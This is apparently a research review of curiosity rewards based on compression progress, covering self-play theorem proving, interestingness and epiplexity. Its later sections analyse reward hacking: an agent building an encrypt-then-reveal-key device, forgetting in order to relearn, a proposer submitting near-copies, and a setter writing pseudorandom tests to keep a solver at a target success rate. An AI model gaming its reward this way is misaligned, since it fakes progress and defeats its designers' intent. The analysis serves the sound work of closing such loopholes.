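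Bailey and colleagues added a third language model, the guide, which scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and they multiplied the difficulty reward by this score. With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter solver eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The small model had an advantage because it had trained on those same theorems for 200 rounds. But they also compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the small model, and estimate that their method would level off at a solve rate about 7% higher.

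Chen and Li (2026) study the same drift mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well enough connected, a proposer that moves through it at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Chen and Li suggest choosing theorems that make the training set more diverse, to keep the proposer from getting stuck among artificially complex ones.

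But diversity is hard to measure. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play systems whose problems look varied but keep exercising the same reasoning skills. A system may also avoid repetition within one batch of problems but return to the same kinds of problem in later batches.

Favoring the hardest problems the solver can manage may also be a mistake. *Question Begets Question* (2026) generates new competition problems as variants of old ones. When the variants came from problems the model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, it kept improving until the end of training. When they came from problems it solved only 1 to 7 times, its performance peaked midway and then declined, because more of the variants were too hard for it.

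*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with an estimate of learning progress. For each new problem, the method computes a gradient g, which gives the direction in which training on that problem would change the model's weights. It compares g with the average gradient g_ref for a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

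The reward is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When they point the same way, a small training step on the new problem should also improve the model on the reference problems, so the method can estimate a problem's value without training on it first.

In one test, the model practiced on coding problems it had written itself, while the reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems. The table gives average test scores in percent.

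| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver trained) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Agreement with the reference problems | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Again, rewarding difficulty improved little on training the solver alone. The new reward did better on both, but its lead in mathematics is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

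A related method, SOAR, measures progress directly by training a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and then testing that copy. *CompassPlay* reports that 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU hours, more than 200 steps with the gradient reward took.

A proposer can also exploit the gradient reward. In a theorem-proving version, the proposer saw the theorem whose proof served as the reference. It learned to copy that theorem with slight changes, and by the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

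### Asking a language model what is interesting

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber adopt Hughes and colleagues' (2024) description of an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. PowerPlay's test matches this closely, since the old solver must fail at a new task and the changed one must succeed. But an arbitrary task such as "given 5, answer 7" can also pass the test.

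Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) argue in *OMNI-EPIC* that this problem isn't specific to any one formula. An agent can learn to kick a ball into a goal, then into the same goal a little to the left, and so on without end. Each task may be new and bring real progress, so a measure of progress won't rule it out. Adding a formal measure of novelty doesn't help, because an agent that optimizes it will find differences that don't matter. People can usually tell that the tenth goal position isn't worth practicing, even if they can't state the rule. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing about what is worth doing, so Faldor and colleagues use one to judge which tasks are worthwhile, an approach that began with *OMNI* (2023).

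Their system keeps an archive of tasks that its simulated robots have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads some of these and proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. It then writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. A check compares the proposal with similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. If the task passes, a robot trains on it, starting from the skills learned on the most similar earlier one. In one run, robots that had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments went on to cross a bridge with both. They learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6.

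Faldor and colleagues compared the system with a version that did not judge whether tasks were interesting. The full system produced a wider variety of tasks and more tasks that were new, solved and interesting. However, a language model was used to classify tasks as interesting, which favors a system that uses the same kind of judge. In the test of variety, no robots were trained, and the system treated every task as learnable. Despite its name, the version without judgments, "Learning Progress Only", did not choose tasks by measured progress. The comparison shows that asking for interesting tasks increases variety, but not that a language model's judgment works better than a reward for compression progress.

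Bailey and colleagues provide better evidence for this side of the argument, because they measured success by the number of target theorems proved, not by how interesting the practice theorems were. Their guide, a language model, kept the proposer useful where a reward for difficulty alone had failed. But it needed the researchers to repeatedly read the generated theorems, look for flaws and instruct it to mark down theorems that had them.

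Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice but question how far it will generalize. A language model that imitates human taste predicts what a person would want to learn next, but a machine has different knowledge and learns differently, so it may not learn from the same things. A language model also has no special ability to predict which data it could itself learn to compress. In fields that people have not explored, human writing may offer little help in telling promising directions from dead ends.

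OMNI-EPIC partly answers the first objection by training its robots and recording their failures. After one robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, for example, the system stopped combining pushing with platforms. The language model selects tasks that seem worth trying, but the robot's training determines what it can learn. The experiment does less to answer the objection about unexplored fields, because its tasks involve balls, boxes and bridges, which people have written about at length.

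## Can an agent tell in advance what will be interesting?

An agent rewarded for compression progress learns how much progress a piece of data allows only after studying it. If it has only enough computing time to study one of two archives, it will know how many bits it saved on that one but not how many it would have saved on the other. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that interestingness should therefore be a forecast of how much more progress a learner will make if it keeps working on something. This is close to the everyday sense of the word, in which something is interesting because there seems to be more to find out about it. Schmidhuber's earlier definition instead measures progress as it happens.

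An agent could try to learn from experience to forecast what will be interesting, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber see three obstacles. The correct forecast changes as the agent learns. Each training example may take a full training phase to produce. And neural networks learn from large batches, so it is hard to work out which items in a batch reduced the error.

There are partial remedies. MAGELLAN's predictor applies what it learns about one goal to similar goals. Having a language model imitate human judgment takes little computation, but it describes what interests people, which may not be what interests the agent. Small pilot runs can also replace some large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text, and checked how well the small models predicted which collections would be best for the largest. Accurate predictions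 took much less computation for some tests than for others, and for a few tests, small models of every size predicted poorly.

### Shorter descriptions that take longer to run

Herrmann and Schmidhuber look for a forecast that the agent doesn't have to learn. They join the agent's compressed history and the new object into one string x, and consider the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. If r is small, the program has to contain x in full. As r grows, shorter programs have time to compute x, until the program's length reaches the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The length never increases as r grows, and each drop represents a discovery.

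A string is logically deep if the curve keeps dropping at very long runtimes. A thousand coin tosses aren't deep, because the curve never drops, and neither is 0001 repeated many times, because it drops at once. The final state of a complicated simulation after a billion steps is a better candidate. A few lines of code may describe it, but if there is no shortcut, they take a billion steps to run.

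A related idea, sophistication, measures how much of a string's description is structure rather than random detail. One can describe a string by naming a set that contains it and then giving its position in the set. For a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads, naming the set of all such sequences takes about 10 bits, and picking out one of them takes another 464. Fixing individual tosses would make the set smaller, but specifying them takes at least as many bits as it saves. Apart from a fixed overhead, the sophistication is therefore about 10 of the description's 474 bits.

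The two ideas are linked by the busy beaver function BB(m), the largest number of steps an m-bit program can run before halting. If describing all of a string's structure takes m bits, its curve drops for the last time at a runtime of about BB(m).

### Why a long plateau is a bad sign

Suppose an agent has a 1,000-bit string and its best description takes 600 bits, of which 100 name a set and 500 give the position. It has since considered every set that takes fewer than 200 bits to name, without finding a shorter description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the difference of 100 bits the stagnation length. If t is how far the agent has looked and m the point of the last drop, they prove that

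chance of a further drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Each further bit of fruitless search halves the chance, which in this example is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The proof counts strings. About 2⁵⁰⁰ strings fit the observed curve and have no more structure, since the 500 bits of position can take any value. Describing a string with a further drop takes at least 200 bits to specify its set and fewer than 600 bits in total. That leaves fewer than 400 bits free, so there are only about 2⁴⁰⁰ such strings.

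The result also depends on which strings the agent expects to see. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, which they explain by imagining a monkey typing at random. Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself, so all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program, so strings that short programs can produce are more likely. Under the speed prior, it must also type a time limit, which makes long computations unlikely. The table applies their formulas to the example.

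| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 400 times higher | 200 bits |
| Speed | Practically zero | 200 bits |

Expected progress, the chance multiplied by the saving, is about 40,000 times as large under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. It is almost zero under the speed prior because, on the busy beaver scale, the next discovery would take vastly longer to run than the last.

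Under the length and algorithmic priors, the best object to work on is the one with the most recent breakthrough. The size of that breakthrough and the number of earlier ones hardly matter.

### Running every short program

Nobody can run programs for busy beaver times, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the idea on three very simple kinds of computer that can in principle compute anything. They ran every program up to a certain length, for at most 100,000 steps each:

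- About 120 million tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a word and add others at the end.
- About 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbors. The row had 512 cells joined in a ring.
- About 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven.

Many strings were each produced by several programs with different runtimes. For these strings, they could plot the actual curve of program length against runtime, stop at some point, and measure how much shorter the description would still become. They then averaged the results under each prior, weighting each string by its probability.

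In all three systems, the remaining progress shrank toward zero as the time since the last drop increased, and it was largest under the algorithmic prior. Estimates under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory. Under that prior, each doubling of runtime adds a penalty of roughly one bit, so a limit of 100,000 steps caps the penalty at about 17 bits. In Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly, the speed and algorithmic priors gave similar results.

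### How much the theorem can tell a real learner

The experiments show that the pattern isn't confined to busy beaver times. But the programs were tiny, and exhaustive search found them, whereas a real learner has to discover its compressors. The curve counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. A pseudorandom stream, for example, has a short, fast program, so its curve drops almost immediately, yet no feasible learner would make that progress.

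The formula is also approximate, because its exponent can be off by some multiple of log n, where n is the length of the string. For a million-bit string, log₂ n is about 20, so we could infer little from a stagnation length of 20 bits.

There is also no practical way to convert bits of stagnation into hours of work, because no program can compute the busy beaver function. For example, we can't use the theorem to tell whether the more than two centuries between Newton's law of gravity and general relativity were a long stagnation or almost none.

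The priors may also be wrong about the world. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) stress that the forecast is highly sensitive to the distribution of objects. They expect some objects, such as living organisms, the weather or the Mandelbrot set, to yield discoveries at every level of detail. For these scale-free objects, a long record of progress should predict further discoveries better than the date of the last breakthrough. Nobody has yet worked out formally which priors would favor such objects.

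An agent may also recognize what it is looking at and expect a mathematical proof to be more interesting than a list of passwords. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using such knowledge amounts to choosing a better prior. That is reasonable, but it means that much of a knowledgeable agent's forecast would come from the content of the data, which their theorem does not cover.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

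Finzi and colleagues build the learner's limits into the measure itself. Among all the probabilistic models that run within a time limit T, they take the model P that gives the shortest two-part code for the data X:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term, the length of this best model in bits, is the data's epiplexity. It measures the structure the learner has to store, and the second term measures what still looks random to the learner. Schmidhuber's agent gets a reward when the total falls.

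A rough estimate of epiplexity is the sum, over a training run, of how far the loss on each new batch lies above the final loss. Suppose a model trains on 100 batches and the loss starts at 10 bits per batch. On noise, the loss stays at 10, so the estimate is zero. On a trivial pattern, it falls to 1 after the first batch, which gives 9 bits. If it falls steadily from 10 to 5, the estimate is about 250 bits. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to define a "Goldilocks Zone" for models that train on their own data, in which the data is neither too simple nor too hard.

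Finzi and colleagues compared natural datasets under the same computing limit. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which more than 99% of the information was random. They also trained models on chess games written in two orders. Putting the final board before the moves made the games harder to predict but raised their epiplexity. The model trained on this order was better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

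Epiplexity and compression progress can move in opposite directions. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a cellular automaton many steps ahead, epiplexity at first rose with computing power, apparently because the networks learned more rules of thumb about the moving patterns. With enough computing power, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better. Total description length and epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because simulating the automaton takes a shorter program than encoding all those rules of thumb. An agent rewarded for compression progress would earn a large reward for that drop in description length, even though epiplexity fell.

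### Forecasting gains from training data

Estimating epiplexity this way still requires training on the data first. But a language model's loss often falls along a smooth curve, which one can extend to predict further improvement. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) fits such a curve to each kind of text during training, and combines the predicted improvement with an estimate of how much that text has contributed to learning. This solves part of the compute and credit problems without separate pilot models.

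Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use similar curves to forecast epiplexity. In the simplest case, the loss after n tokens of one kind of text is

L(n) = ε + βn^−α

where ε is the loss that no amount of training removes, and α and β describe how the rest declines. The forecast gain from one more token is then α(L − ε). It is zero for noise, where the loss is already at its floor, and for text the model has mastered. Their method, EpiSelect, also estimates how much each kind of text helps with the others, and draws more training text from the kinds with higher forecasts.

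The table gives average scores on ten language tests, in percent, after training on 15 billion tokens.

| Choice of training text | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| *Adaptive Data Optimization* | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 | 43.3 |

The forecast helped, but its lead over the older method was negligible for the small model and half a point for the larger one.

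Su and colleagues also trained a language model to write practice text for another. They rewarded the writer according to how much the learner's loss fell on all the text the writer had produced so far. This is Schmidhuber's rule of scoring the old and new compressors on the same history, but without a penalty for the compressor's size. Over time, the writer in effect learns to predict which text will bring progress. On a set of language tests, the learner scored 76.7, compared with 76.0 for a learner that practiced on text from an untrained writer. Su and colleagues consider such differences small relative to the variation between runs. The method did not help when both models started from random weights.

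Data with more structure won't necessarily help with a given task. Su and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and later test scores across five kinds of text, but that is only five data points. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two artificial datasets, one with rich background patterns and few cues relevant to a later test, and the other with the reverse. A score for learned structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, yet the second led to better test results in two of them. Li's score was essentially the lowest loss the model reached, a poor substitute for epiplexity because endlessly repeated data would score very well. But epiplexity may also fail to predict what helps with a particular task, and Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that it measures structure whether or not that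 structure is useful.

Epiplexity forecasts and the recency rule give the same results for noise and for material a model has mastered, but they differ when the model is still improving on two kinds of text. Suppose that, after equal amounts of training on each, its loss is falling ten times as fast on computer code as on legal documents. The recency rule rates both about equally promising because both have just brought progress, but the epiplexity forecast is ten times higher for code. MAGELLAN and the Minecraft curriculum also use the size of recent progress, though recency affects their scores too, since a task that has stalled soon scores zero.

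For ordinary training text, size is better supported than recency. A smooth loss curve has no sudden last breakthrough, so it resembles the scale-free objects that Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish from their priors. Their recency rule may suit problems where progress comes in rare jumps, but they have not tested it on a neural network yet.

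## Can the reward be collected without learning about the world?

An agent that affects what it observes could produce data it can learn to compress, instead of searching the world for it. It could also let its compressor get worse and then collect a reward for repairing it. Whether these tricks work depends on what Schmidhuber's reward adds up to over the agent's lifetime.

### The lifetime total

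The reward compares two compressors on the history up to the newest observation. The old compressor's cost for that history has two parts: the bits it already needed for the earlier history, and the extra bits it needs for the new observation. Call the extra bits the arrival cost, a(t+1). The reward formula then becomes

r(t+1) = a(t+1) + C(p(t), h(≤t)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

The last two terms are the cost of the stored history before and after the step. Over many steps, the "after" of each step cancels the "before" of the next. For an agent that starts with nothing stored, T steps bring a total reward of

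Σ a(t) − C(p(T), h(≤T))

Lifetime reward therefore equals the total bits needed to encode the data as it arrived, minus the bits needed to encode the whole history at the end. Schmidhuber defines ideal curiosity as maximizing the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the agent's life, so a perfect controller would try to maximize this difference.

A million bits of static take a million bits to store when they arrive and still take a million at the end, so they earn no reward. A blank screen also earns almost none, because it takes almost no bits to store at either time. The most rewarding data looks random at first but turns out to be simple. The paths of the planets come close, since they puzzled astronomers for centuries before a short law explained them. But the formula doesn't depend on where the data came from.

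The total reward is also higher when the agent learns late, because data takes more bits to encode on arrival if the compressor hasn't yet learned the pattern. This is why an agent that updated its compressor only at the end of 1,000 biased coin tosses collected far more reward than one that updated after every toss.

### A device that encrypts and then reveals the key

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI's goal should be to compress its observations better, and he gave science and art as examples of what this would lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected from the audience that an agent could do much better at this goal by building something that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the cryptographic key. He recalls the exchange in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript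 of a later talk.

Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 256-bit key. The agent can't break the cipher, so it needs a million bits to store the result. Then the device displays the key, which takes another 256 bits to store. The agent can now replace the encrypted data with a program that encrypts a million 1s using the key. If the program takes 5,000 bits, the total falls from 1,000,256 bits to 5,256, and the agent receives a reward of 995,000 bits.

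The agent already has the encryption program when the second round begins, so that round adds little more than a new key to its final compressed history and earns about a million bits of reward. Discovering both the law of free fall and the effect of air resistance in the film of 100 apples saved 16,400 bits. In the first round, the agent learned how the device works. In each later round, it learns only a key that the device has just picked at random, and it can keep earning the reward for as long as the device runs.

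The trick works because using a key is much easier than finding one. The agent can't choose the key in plain view, because Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it does and the key would be in its history from the start. The key has to stay hidden from the agent somewhere in the world for a while, but the agent can then find it without being told. If all but 20 bits of the key are known, the agent can find the rest by trying about a million possibilities, although this discovery has no use outside the game.

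Some revealed keys do teach an agent about the world. Scholars couldn't read Egyptian hieroglyphs until the Rosetta Stone gave them the same text in Greek. Deciphering the hieroglyphs made a large body of puzzling data easier to compress and taught scholars a great deal about ancient Egypt. The reward formula doesn't distinguish keys like this from keys that teach nothing about the world, because in both cases the data takes many bits to encode when it arrives and few once the key is known.

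The revealed key shortens the description of what the agent has already stored, so it is an almost perfect case of the relational compressibility that Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. Their formal measure would assign no value to displaying the key, because a short, fast program containing it existed all along, but a real agent's reward depends on the compressors it can find.

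The lifetime total also resembles Finzi and colleagues' quick estimate of epiplexity, the area under a loss curve above its final level. If a learner trained on the encrypted stream and received a usable key only at the end, this estimate would be about a million bits of structure. Their formal definition avoids the mistake because the best model of the stream and key together is little longer than the encryption program.

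### What if computing time costs something?

Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection in 2009, using a pseudorandom generator that stretches a seed of n bits into a stream of 2ⁿ bits. An agent that can't recognize the pattern needs about 2ⁿ bits to store the stream. Once the agent has the seed, it can store the seed and a short program instead, which takes only about n bits. The reward is the number of bits saved, so a larger n can make it as large as desired, even though most people would find the exercise very dull.

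Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, points out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time and which programs it can find. Suppose first that the agent doesn't count computing time. Without knowing the seed, it can write a program that stores the beginning of the stream, tries every possible seed until one reproduces that beginning, and then generates the rest. This program takes about n bits. The seed also takes n bits, so learning it doesn't shorten the description.

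Now suppose the agent uses Schmidhuber's second measure, program length plus the logarithm of runtime. Trying every seed takes on the order of n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds about n + log₂ n bits to the total. But an agent that knows the seed still needs at least 2ⁿ steps to generate the stream, which adds about n bits. Learning the seed therefore saves at most about log₂ n bits, as Looks concludes. For a 40-bit seed and a stream of about a trillion bits, the saving is only about 5 bits.

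The table applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's device, with a million-bit stream and a 256-bit key. The figures are approximate and leave out the encryption program and the time to decrypt the stream once. Under the logarithmic charge, the key is worth much more than log₂ 256, or 8 bits, because the stream is far shorter than 2²⁵⁶ bits, so decrypting it takes very little time compared with searching through all the keys.

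| How the agent measures cost | Bits before it learns the key | Bits afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, and it can use any program | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Length plus log₂ of runtime, and it can use any program | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| Either measure, but it can't search through the keys | 1,000,000 | 256 | 1,000,000 |

Only the last row describes an agent that anyone could build. Looks notes that Schmidhuber intends his principle for such limited agents. For them, the logarithmic penalty barely matters, since decrypting a million bits might add 20 or 30 bits to it. A penalty proportional to runtime could remove the gain, because decryption takes many steps for each bit. But computing a planet's path from the law of gravity takes many steps too, so this penalty would also discourage some discoveries that the reward is meant to encourage.

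### Information gain pays only for the key

An agent rewarded for information gain has much less reason to build the device, because its prior uncertainty limits how much it can expect to gain. If it is uncertain only about which of 2²⁵⁶ keys the device is using, it can expect to gain at most 256 bits. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain them from the first few hundred bits of the encrypted stream, because almost no other key would produce those bits, and it would then learn nothing more from seeing the key displayed.

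Making the stream a thousand times longer would multiply the compression reward by about a thousand but leave this limit unchanged. For an agent seeking information, the device is no better than any other source of 256 unknown bits, such as a few lines in a book of random digits. The agent may still collect such trivia, but it can't earn a huge reward from a small secret. The guarantee applies to exact Bayesian beliefs, and the reward may exceed the limit if a neural network only approximates information gain.

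### Forgetting for profit

On a fixed history, an agent cannot increase its lifetime total reward by forgetting a pattern and relearning it. Suppose its compressor first needs 10 bits to store the history, and later needs 100 because it has gotten worse. The agent receives −90 for that change and +90 when it relearns the pattern, so the two rewards cancel.

The reward lost by forgetting a pattern and the reward gained by relearning it do not cancel if more data with the same pattern arrives in between. Suppose the agent's history takes 10 bits to encode when it knows the pattern and 100 bits after it forgets, so forgetting loses it 90 bits of reward. More data of the same kind then arrives, bringing the total to 200 bits. Relearning the pattern cuts this to 20, so the agent gains 180 bits of reward, for a net gain of 90. If it had never forgotten, the new data would have added only 10 bits,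 and the agent would have earned nothing. The net gain equals the 90 extra bits needed to encode the new data because the agent had forgotten the pattern.

Schmidhuber's controller can't edit the compressor directly, but it chooses much of the data the compressor learns from. If the compressor is a neural network, it may forget one environment after spending weeks in another. The controller can then return to the forgotten environment and collect reward again as the compressor relearns it. A compressor that keeps training on its entire stored history would be less likely to forget, so the instruction to store everything provides some protection.

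Common changes to the reward affect the profit. The table uses the same numbers and shows the reward for forgetting plus the reward for relearning.

| Rule | No new data arrives | Familiar data arrives in between |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's formula | −90 + 90 = 0 | −90 + 180 = 90 |
| Negative rewards count as zero | 0 + 90 = 90 | 0 + 180 = 180 |
| Absolute progress | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 + 180 = 270 |
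| Only the data now being studied counts | 0 + 90 = 90 | 0 + 90 = 90 |
| The later reward counts half | −90 + 45 = −45 | −90 + 90 = 0 |

Clipping negative rewards removes the penalty for forgetting, and using the absolute value of progress as the reward means the agent is rewarded for forgetting. Absolute progress worked well in Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft curriculum, but the agent there received no reward for it and so had no incentive to forget on purpose.

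Short test windows are attractive because checking the whole history takes a lot of computation. But if the agent is studying something else while it forgets, a short window misses the loss and still registers the later recovery. When new data arrives, the net gain is the same as under Schmidhuber's formula, but the agent no longer has to accept a loss first.

Discounting helps because the loss comes before the gain. If the value of a reward falls by 1% per step, the cycle with familiar data yields a net gain only if the agent can relearn within 68 steps. Discounting doesn't offer similar protection against the encryption device, because the agent loses nothing while it waits for the key, but it does favor devices that reveal their keys quickly.

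Looks adds that people discount differently, valuing a reward r due in t days at about r/(1 + t) today. This can make them change their minds as a reward gets close. Suppose a reader can get 100 bits of progress tomorrow by skipping to the end of a novel, or 180 bits in three days by reading it properly. Today skipping is worth 50 and reading 45. Ten days earlier, skipping was worth about 8 and reading about 13, so the reader would have planned to read it properly. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer works that limit how quickly they can consume the progress, even when those works offer less total reward.

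### Closing the loopholes

Using the best past compressor as the baseline would remove the reward for forgetting and relearning. In the example, the agent would save the version that stored its history in 10 bits. When the familiar data arrived, that version would need 20 bits for the whole history. The relearned compressor also needs 20, so the agent would get no reward for relearning. However, the agent would have to keep old compressors and retest them as the history grows, because a different one may become the best. This baseline also doesn't help against encryption or late learning, since no earlier compressor had captured the pattern.

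Looks proposes weighting the data by importance, so that a learner would be rewarded for compressing the contents of books or pictures of faces, but not the output of a pseudorandom generator. He concedes that this is less elegant than Schmidhuber's rule, though perhaps more practical. It also seems closer to human curiosity, since people care more about faces and relationships than about most other data.

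It is hard to decide when to assign the weights. If they depend on how the data looks on arrival, the encrypted stream counts as worthless, but so do hieroglyphs to someone who can't yet read them. If they depend on what the data turns out to contain, the device can get around them by encrypting photographs of faces. It could also write ordinary-looking letters and use a secret key to choose between pairs of equally good synonyms. A letter with 500 such choices would take about 500 more bits to encode before the agent learned the key than after, and it would look important both times. Importance weights can rule out particular kinds of worthless data, but only if someone anticipates how an agent might disguise it.

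Schmidhuber runs the compressor's learning algorithm separately from the controller, so the controller can't cheat by making the compressor forget or postpone an update. But the controller still selects the data, and the separation may even make the encryption trick easier, because the controller can have a private memory that isn't part of the recorded history. It could pick a key, press two buttons a million times in an order encrypted with that key, and then enter the key. Until then, the compressor would have a record of the presses but not the key. Recording the controller's internal state as well would put the key in the history from the start, but a limited compressor might still fail to recognize it.

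### Has anyone seen this happen?

There seem to be no published reports of an agent building anything like Yudkowsky's device, or forgetting on purpose to collect a progress reward. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because few systems use such a reward and most of their agents could not plan a trick of this kind. Gaming can also take a long time to appear. Bailey and colleagues found that their theorem proposer, which was rewarded for difficulty, drifted toward convoluted statements. They attribute the discovery partly to running self-play for longer than earlier studies had. Their main run went through the target theorems more than 230 times.

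Su and colleagues rewarded a writer model for another model's progress, which probably gave the writer a better opportunity than most to earn reward with worthless puzzles. But its text helped the learner on outside tests slightly more than an untrained writer's did, so it can't have been producing only such puzzles. The learner would also have had to learn a cipher before a revealed key could help it.

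The closest documented case is a proposer in *CompassPlay* that learned to submit near-copies of its reference theorem. In one check, 77.5% of its theorems were the original with only the names changed. The reward was a forecast of progress, and a copy scored highly because it would change the solver's weights in almost the same way as the original. But the solver had already proved the original, so it could learn little from a copy.

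Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut the share of pure renamings to 1%. Between rounds 15 and 115, the solver proved an average of 13.6 more target theorems with this combined reward than with a reward for difficulty. It still proved 3.1 more with the original reward, despite the copying, but 7.9 fewer with a reward for novelty alone. These differences are small among 3,323 targets, and each method had only one run. In the coding version, the proposer never saw the reference problems, and the researchers did not need to add a novelty term.

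A reward for measured progress on hidden problems, like the one in SOAR, should be harder to game. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR and ran it once, and the solver's average coding score fell from 46.6% to 42.2%. The likely cause was a weak signal, since each step produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems. The rebuilt version also differed from the original method in several ways.

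*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutoring models that earn reward for a simulated student's measured learning gains. If the test repeats the question, a tutor can raise the score by giving away the answer, much as the encryption device reveals its key. The paper finds that such a reward favors teaching over telling students the answer only when learning is measured in certain ways, and it recommends rewarding what students can do on their own. Its evidence for the separate effect of each measurement choice comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, with one random seed per setting.

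Many better-known failures involve rewards for confidence or agreement, which stay high after learning has stopped. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested five confidence rewards on a small language model. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer made the model's answers very short, since each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy made it repeat itself. These models resemble Schmidhuber's imaginary agent, which stays in the dark because darkness is easy to predict. A reward for compression progress would have stopped once the repetition became predictable.

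Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a solver to predict programs' outputs and rewarded it when its attempts at the same program agreed. When they admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1%, while the solver earned nearly the maximum reward within about 200 steps. Ambiguous programs earned more reward than clear ones because they made agreement easy. Rewarding correct outputs didn't prevent the collapse, because programs with unstable outputs filled the training set.

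Pu and colleagues' results support filtering data before computing any reward. However, their filter would not stop the encryption trick, because a program that encrypts a million 1s with a fixed key runs successfully and gives the same output every time.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes what a capable problem-setter could do in theory if its reward depended on difficulty. The setter could write a test that passes or fails according to a pseudorandom number computed from the solver's code. With eight attempts per problem, the setter's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, and this test could keep the rate there forever. A reward for the solver's progress would be zero in this case, because the solver never improves. The setter could also keep assigning longer multiplications, but these would bring a progress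 reward only while the solver was getting better at them.

The paper recommends basing problems on large, varied collections of real code and keeping the setter close to its original instructions. It also advises against running self-play long enough for the setter to find its best strategy. Schmidhuber's ideal controller, by contrast, would find that strategy if it could.

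## Are people curious about what they are learning fastest?

Schmidhuber proposed testing his theory by asking people to rate how rewarding it feels to learn a hidden pattern. If the theory is right, the ratings should peak when people's predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once the improvement stops. He also suggested measuring brain activity at the same time, to see whether reward signals coincide with improvements in the neurons that do the predicting. The closest existing studies record what infants look at, or what children and adults choose to do, rather than asking for such ratings.

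### Medium difficulty or fast progress?

Many of these studies find that people prefer things of medium difficulty. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theory, since neither a pattern one has mastered nor pure noise allows any progress, but people could also prefer medium difficulty without being sensitive to progress.

Suppose someone guesses correctly 60% of the time in two games. In the first, their success rate has risen from 40% over the past few minutes. In the second, which contains a random element, it has stayed at 60% from the start. Someone who likes medium difficulty should find the games equally attractive, while someone who likes progress should prefer the first. An experiment can distinguish the two preferences only if it includes something like the second game, or at least tracks how each person's performance changes.

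### When infants look away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed animations to 42 infants aged seven and eight months. A screen in front of a box rose and fell repeatedly, revealing either a toy or an empty box. In some sequences the toy was almost always there, and in others it rarely was. Each sequence continued until the infant looked away for more than a second.

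Kidd and colleagues used a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of each event, given what the infant had already seen. They measured an event's complexity by its code length. Infants were least likely to look away from events of about 1.25 bits, which have a probability of about 42%. They were more likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising.

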